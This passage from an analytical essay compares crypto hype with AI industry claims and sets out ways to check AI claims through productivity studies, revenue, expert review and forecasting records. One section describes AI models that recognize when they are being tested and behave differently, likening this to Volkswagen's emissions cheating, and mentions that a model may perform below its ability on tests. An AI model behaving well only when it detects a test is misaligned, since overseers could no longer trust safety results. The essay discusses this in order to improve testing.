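A failed output can also be useful. Suppose a research report takes an employee ten hours. If she can repair a 65 percent draft in four hours, the model saves her six. If finding the draft's mistakes takes eleven hours, she is better off without it. Epoch's score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures whether the model can replace the employee, not whether it can help her.

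The Remote Labor Index is a larger test of replacement, built from 240 freelance projects that clients paid for. Human judges compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered on the same project. When the index launched in 2025, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of them. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from better software around the models. Stronger models have come out since.

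### Twice the pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

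The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Much else could have changed at the company in that time, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that starting to use AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among AI users and non-users alike. It might also be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers, but the data can't show that.

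Even the 1.5 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When He and colleagues used two stricter methods, the average gain from starting to use AI fell to 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant. They think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also close to ideal for AI, with many new projects and no spending limits, and they advise treating their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

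The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, as staff may do when a company sets a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

The added code created more work for reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review replaced much of the lost human review. Any resulting decline in quality that takes a year to appear would not be in these figures. He et al. say they did not measure what the added code accomplished.

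Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

These figures can all be right. Suppose writing code takes 35 percent of the time needed to release a program, and the other 65 percent goes on deciding what to build, testing and review. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to

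0.65 + 0.35/2.8 = 0.775

of what it was, which allows 29 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the firm could release only 54 percent more (1/0.65). The 35 percent is invented, but almost any firm will have work besides coding that limits it. And people don't have more hours in which to try new software, so more releases may simply compete for the same users.

### From no AI to last winter's AI

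In its first trial of AI at work, in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The models in that trial are far out of date, so the 19 percent figure no longer describes current tools. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many companies judge AI tools by asking staff whether the tools help.

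In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR doubted this figure because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

By late 2026, many programmers no longer normally worked without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Fable 5. Everybody had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

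This design solves the problem of reluctant volunteers, since everybody gets a good model. But it covers only one task, whose result can be measured in time. It also measures the gain from replacing an older model with a newer one, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to upgrade. To find out whether AI is worth having at all, a firm would need to compare working with the model to working without it.

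### What revenue shows

Payment for use is better evidence of usefulness than the price of a token. Someone who buys a Colacoin for $1 may never want a soda, and will profit if somebody else later pays $2 for the coin. A high price therefore shows only that buyers expect others to buy the coin later. Someone who pays $20 for a month of an AI service can't resell it. If they pay again after using it for a month, the service was probably worth about $20 or more to them.

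At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The tool's cost per pull request went from under $2 to about $19. Still, if an engineer costs the firm $12,000 a month, a real productivity gain of about 7 percent would cover the April spending. The firm also stopped using another AI tool, Cursor, in February 2026, so it wasn't renewing everything out of habit. But its managers had publicly committed themselves to AI, and the developers weren't spending their own money.

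Total revenue is less informative than renewals, because trial budgets can make it grow while customers leave. In this invented case, 1,000 firms each spend $10,000 from a budget for trying out AI, and 700 of them quit after a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Customers who renewed | 0 | 300 |
| Revenue | $10 million | $18 million |

Revenue rose 80 percent, although 70 percent of the firms that tried the product didn't want it again. The seller will eventually run out of new firms to sell to, but that may take years.

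A subsidy can also hide a lack of demand. If a service costs $35 a month to run and sells for $20, its customers have shown only that it is worth $20 to them. Terra's lending program, Anchor, had plenty of depositors as long as it paid them 19.5 percent. Investors in an AI developer can cover such losses for a long time, so a customer who depends on the service should ask whether it would still be worth buying at $35. Falling costs may close the gap before the subsidy ends, though this was never likely at Anchor.

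Suppliers can also pay for their own sales. Suppose a chip company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip company's products. The chip company reports $1 billion in sales, but none of that money came from AI users. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing. The buyer in these deals gets real computing power and may earn a lot with it, so they aren't wash trades. An AI developer can do the same by investing in startups that buy its models. The most convincing revenue comes from customers who have renewed at full price and received no investment from the seller.

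Even then, revenue shows only that the buyer wanted the product. A student may pay every month for essays that teach them nothing. Revenue can also understate usefulness, since many people use AI for free, and a firm that saves $1,000 with a $20 subscription still pays only $20.

### Studies that finish after the model is gone

He and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and the newest model in their data was Opus 4.6. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2. Outdated results were less of a problem for blockchain evaluators, since ASX spent almost five years on a single system replacement.

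An old measurement of speed will usually be too low. Judging by METR's figure of 1.8 times, developers at He's company could now write code considerably faster than in April. But an old result is not a safe minimum for every measure, because a faster model also gives reviewers more to read.

Findings about the rest of the work should last longer. A firm that was short of reviewers in April will still be short of them with a better model, unless it trusts the model to review. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, which would fit this explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release.

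The check used on blockchain pilots also works for AI, with changes to the timing and the comparison. Testers can measure speed with short trials repeated for each new model, as METR and Epoch have begun to do. A company can measure outcomes by giving each new model to a random half of its teams a month early and recording what those teams ship and how long they spend on corrections. Some defects take more than a month to appear. The company has to keep counting those long after it has replaced the model, because the code the model wrote will still be running.

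## Where the comparison between crypto and AI fails

Most of the checks that caught false crypto claims needed changes before they worked on AI, and a few didn't work at all. Some people would say this is because the two industries were never alike. Others think they are the same kind of business, with different products that are sometimes sold by the same people.

### The case for the comparison

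In 2024, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, said that AI, like crypto, had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", and that this "clouds the science and the research" (Sloan, 2024, *Is AI the new crypto?*). Sloan thought the funding, at least, was comparable. Crypto startups raised almost $50 billion in 2021 and 2022 but less than $10 billion in 2023, while Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach as much as $200 billion by 2025.

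Hassabis was complaining about the people AI attracts, not AI itself. Some critics of crypto go further. Amy Castor and David Gerard wrote in *Crypto collapse?* (2023) that the people running cons in AI closely resemble those in crypto and "are often the same guys". Show notes for an interview with Gerard on the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy describe both crypto and the AI bubble as scams funded by venture capitalists.

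The comparison requires only similar incentives, not the same people working in both industries. The 2026 post *Against Credulous AI Hype* never mentions crypto, but its main argument would also apply to a token seller's white paper. A new model costs billions of dollars and can attract billions more, so the post treats the launch documents as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors". It suggests that Anthropic may have been trying to build excitement before selling shares to the public when it announced Mythos without releasing it. Employees who own shares in an AI company also gain when outsiders are impressed, much as founders who held tokens did.

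AI companies advertise their products, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the claims are false. For example, drug companies also advertise, and many of their drugs work.

### The case against it

One reply objected that the post was stricter with optimistic evidence than with pessimistic evidence. The post had cited an "independent analysis" in which small, public models found many of the same software flaws as Mythos, but the analysis came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws and had given the models selected pieces of code. The same reply said that calling your own product extremely dangerous "is not a common marketing tactic". A sincere warning can still be good publicity, though, and another commenter answered that OpenAI had used this tactic with GPT-2, an early model.

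CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, argues that AI differs in kind from earlier fads such as virtual reality and NFTs (tokens that stand for a unique item, often a digital picture) by "enhancing cognitive capabilities rather than just physical ones or information access", and because AI can help to build better AI. CFG also points to real revenue, such as the $3.7 billion that OpenAI expected for 2024. The revenue argument is now much stronger, because by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year.

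Molly White, a software engineer known for documenting crypto's failures, thinks the comparison between crypto and AI partly holds. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), she called her feelings about AI "actually pretty similar" to her feelings about blockchains. She thought both did a poor job at much of what people tried to use them for. But she found AI "more broadly useful" and compared it to a sometimes sloppy intern. Her main objection was that AI's modest benefits didn't justify the electricity use, badly paid labor and lost jobs.

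Some of White's description is now out of date. She wrote that AI was not going to "architect a project for you" or come up with novel ideas, but models have since built a working compiler and supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm. Her question about AI's downsides still applies, since a more capable model can also do more harm.

There is a convincing case that AI products differ from crypto products, but it does little to weaken the argument that developers in both industries have incentives to exaggerate, because a company with a good product can still overstate what it does. The differences therefore matter mainly for choosing how to check a claim.

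### Users can try the product

White dismissed AI tools after her first tests gave mediocre results, but she found them useful after spending more time learning how to prompt them. A Colacoin buyer could have tested whether the coin transferred properly, but not whether it was a good purchase, because that depended on what later buyers would pay.

This difference strengthens Bitwise's simplest check, which was to compare a large claim with what anyone can observe. Millions of people do that with AI every day, so a developer can't exaggerate an ordinary ability of a released model for long. Trying the product is much less useful for judging safety, since few users will see a rare failure.

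The comparison also fails when the buyer cannot notice a bad result. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote about Bitcoin before co-writing the book *AI Snake Oil*, gives an example in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* (Capitalisn't). Around 2018, companies were selling software that claimed to judge job applicants from their body language and facial expressions in a 30-second video. Narayanan calls it "an elaborate random-number generator". Employers bought it because it gave them a seemingly objective way to cut a thousand applications to twenty, and they would never find out how well the other 980 applicants would have done the job.

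The public also can't try a model that a developer keeps to itself. Investors in AI companies are in much the same position as token holders, because their gains depend largely on what later buyers will pay for their shares. Narayanan thinks that AI, like the internet before it, may go through a bubble that bursts and still deliver much of what people hoped for over the next couple of decades. So a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that the developers' claims were false.

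### Experts have confirmed AI results

In June 2022, the security expert Bruce Schneier and other computer scientists and engineers wrote to leaders of the US Congress, urging them to be skeptical of the crypto industry's claims. They doubted that blockchains were suited to most of the uses promoters proposed, though they did not dispute the cryptography.

Outside experts have confirmed some of AI's most important results, including machine-checked proofs and thousands of software flaws. They have also tested AI in medicine, and CFG cites early results from a large randomized trial in breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers and colleagues, reports the trial's later results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists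 without it, and raised no more false alarms.

Expert review is more useful for AI than one might expect from crypto, where accountants sometimes signed reports on businesses they didn't understand. But each confirmation applies only to the result the experts checked. A trial of software that reads X-rays provides very little evidence about whether a chatbot gives good medical advice.

Experts also have conflicts of interest. Narayanan says that these get much less attention in computer science than in medicine, and that people assume every professor has a startup or ties to a big technology company. Academics also often depend on those companies for data and computing power. He thinks some researchers should take no money from the industry, though he doesn't want all of them to avoid it.

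### A claim can be too low

AI developers have reasons to play down some of their models' abilities, whereas crypto exchanges had no reason to underreport their trading. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A developer can also understate an ability by accident if it tests the model badly.

A low result from one AI system can understate what AI is able to find. Mythos found one confirmed vulnerability in curl, the data-transfer program. In the discussion under *Against Credulous AI Hype*, AISLE's founder writes that the company searched curl again afterward and found six that Mythos had missed. AISLE has an interest in saying so, but the flaws are publicly registered.

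AISLE credits the software around its models more than the models themselves. Running different models with the same software, as the internet company Cloudflare did, separates the effect of the model from that of the software. According to a commenter in that discussion, the other models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos but tended to stop before turning them into a working attack. Counting only bugs would have missed most of the difference between the models.

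The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds on 20 percent of attempts, its success rate on a test that allows one attempt would be 20 percent, but an attacker who can make five independent attempts and recognize a success will succeed 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. The tester therefore has to report the tools, the number of attempts and the effort spent on getting the best performance, and readers should treat the score as a minimum. Crypto does have a parallel in the debts that companies such as FTX left out of their accounts.

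### A model can react to being tested

Counting bitcoins doesn't change them. Their owner can cheat by borrowing more before the count, as Tether did with dollars, but an accountant can prevent this by not announcing the date. Surprise works less well with an AI model, which may be able to detect from a question's wording that it is being tested and answer differently.

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

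This weakens any safety claim based on a clean test record. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognized 900 of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. In practice, the tester doesn't know how many tests the model recognized. Testers can make their questions look more like real work, and developers can monitor the model in ordinary use.

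This problem mostly doesn't affect claims about what a model can do. A model that recognizes a test could perform below its ability, but recognizing the test doesn't enable it to write a valid proof that it otherwise couldn't.

### No single specification covers a general model

Cohney and colleagues could compare a token's code with its white paper because the seller had made a few exact promises, such as a limit of one million coins. A general AI model has no such list of promises. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 497*, Narayanan says developers build a general model once but then have to test it in law, medicine and "hundreds of other settings".

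Doing well on one kind of task doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Narayanan gives the example of DoNotPay, a company that claimed to have built a robot lawyer. It offered $1 million to any lawyer who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court by repeating what the robot told them through AirPods. There was no robot lawyer, and the company got into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission. Narayanan thinks people believed the claim partly because they had read about AI passing bar exams, but "a lawyer's job is not to answer bar-exam questions all day".

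A newer model can also be worse at some tasks. *Against Credulous AI Hype* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did significantly worse than an earlier model on a test of finding information hidden among distracting passages in a long text. Anthropic replied that the test "isn't how people actually use long context". That may be true of most customers, but a law firm comparing 40 nearly identical contracts would want to know about the drop.

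Averages can hide such weaknesses. A model that gets everything right on 19 kinds of task and everything wrong on the twentieth scores 95 percent overall. If the twentieth is calculating drug doses, a hospital can't rely on the average.

Comparing a product with its specification therefore still works, but the customer usually has to write the specification. A hospital, for example, should list the tasks it wants done and the errors it can't accept, and test for both. Narrower products, such as software that only reads mammograms, are easier to check. Developers can also make exact promises about the system around a general model. An engineer can check a promise like "This agent can't connect to the internet" much as Cohney and colleagues checked a lock-up.

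### Forecasters mostly expected too little

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. If AI companies had exaggerated as much as crypto companies did, people who listened to them should have expected too much. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

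| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

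AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

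Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual 40.7. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88 percent, against 80.9), and underestimated it on a hacking benchmark (62 percent, against 82). Their largest miss was on the combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, which they put at $16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion. So people who already expected fast progress were roughly right about benchmarks but still underestimated sales.

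Some bold predictions have failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing are a tiny, unrepresentative sample. The site also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true a year late, while Todd would call it only a little too optimistic. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario "AI 2027", has also admitted that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025.

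Todd's scoring also has limits. He had publicly argued for fast progress, and he was partly marking his own work. Eighteen months is a short period, and progress may have been unusually fast during it. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* cites a 2022 review that found futurists' predictions, and the reasoning behind them, generally wrong. Part of the FrontierMath surprise may come from Epoch correcting faulty problems in 2026, which the forecasters could not have known about. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the economy as a whole.

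More importantly, these forecasts were about how fast the whole field would move, and a particular company's claim can be false even when the field moves quickly. On FrontierMath, the o3 that OpenAI sold scored far below the o3 it had announced, yet forecasters still underestimated how well later models would do. Todd's results are a good reason not to assume that every AI claim is inflated, but they don't prove that any particular claim is true.

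### A skeptic and a believer

Suppose a developer says its new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Ana remembers the crypto boom and gives the claim a 10 percent chance of being true. Ben has read Todd and gives it 60 percent.

The developer stages a demonstration, and the model breaks into a network. Suppose 90 percent of true claims would pass such a demonstration, but so would 60 percent of false ones, because the developer chose the network and could practice on it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the claim is true. If *p* is the starting probability and *f* is the share of false claims that pass, it is

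0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose Ana looks at 1,000 similar claims and expects 100 of them to be true. She would expect 90 of the true claims to pass the demonstration, along with 540 of the 900 false ones. So only 90 of the 630 claims that passed, or about 14 percent, would be true.

Suppose that, instead of the demonstration, an outside team tests the model on a network the developer has never seen. True claims still pass 90 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of false claims do.

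| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 60% |
| After the demonstration (60% of false claims pass) | 14% | 69% |
| After the outside test instead (5% of false claims pass) | 67% | 96% |

The demonstration leaves Ana and Ben 55 points apart instead of 50, although both reasoned correctly. The outside test narrows the gap to about 30 points, and both now think the claim is probably true. Arguing about whether AI is like crypto could change their starting estimates, but a test that few false claims can pass does far more to settle whether the claim is true.

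If the model fails the outside test, Ben's estimate falls to about 14 percent. But that assumes the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they tested it so poorly that only half of true claims would pass, Ben should still give the claim a 44 percent chance. These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI demonstrations. The crypto cases suggest that false claims can pass often when the seller controls the test, as Nate allegedly did with its app.

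### The cost of dismissing a true warning

Disbelief was a sensible default for most people during the crypto boom, because they could lose their savings by believing in a bad token but would only miss a profit by dismissing a promising one. Disbelief is a riskier default when the claim is that a model can do something dangerous.

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a hospital. If the developer's claim is true and a hospital does nothing, a break-in will cost it $5 million. Complete protection costs $200,000, which is worth paying if the claim has more than a 4 percent chance of being true ($200,000 divided by $5 million). Even Ana, who thinks the claim is probably false, puts its chance above 4 percent, so both should pay before seeing any evidence.

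If protection costs $1 million instead, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Ben should pay at once. Ana shouldn't pay at 10 percent, or at 14 percent after the demonstration, but she should after a successful outside test. A better test is most useful to people like Ana, whose decision depends on the result.

Forecasters in Epoch's survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Their forecast wasn't badly wrong, but anyone who had rounded it down to "no" would have been unprepared.

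Dismissing warnings was sometimes a mistake in crypto too, and people who ignored the doubts about Terra lost money. But believing every warning about AI would also be a mistake. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* suspects AI companies of "scaring people into buying a subscription", and a company could also use a false warning to win rules that burden its rivals. A hospital that spent $200,000 on every alarming announcement would have less to spend on patients. It would do better to start by installing the security updates it has been putting off, which it needs whether or not the claim is true, and to wait for the outside test before rebuilding its network.
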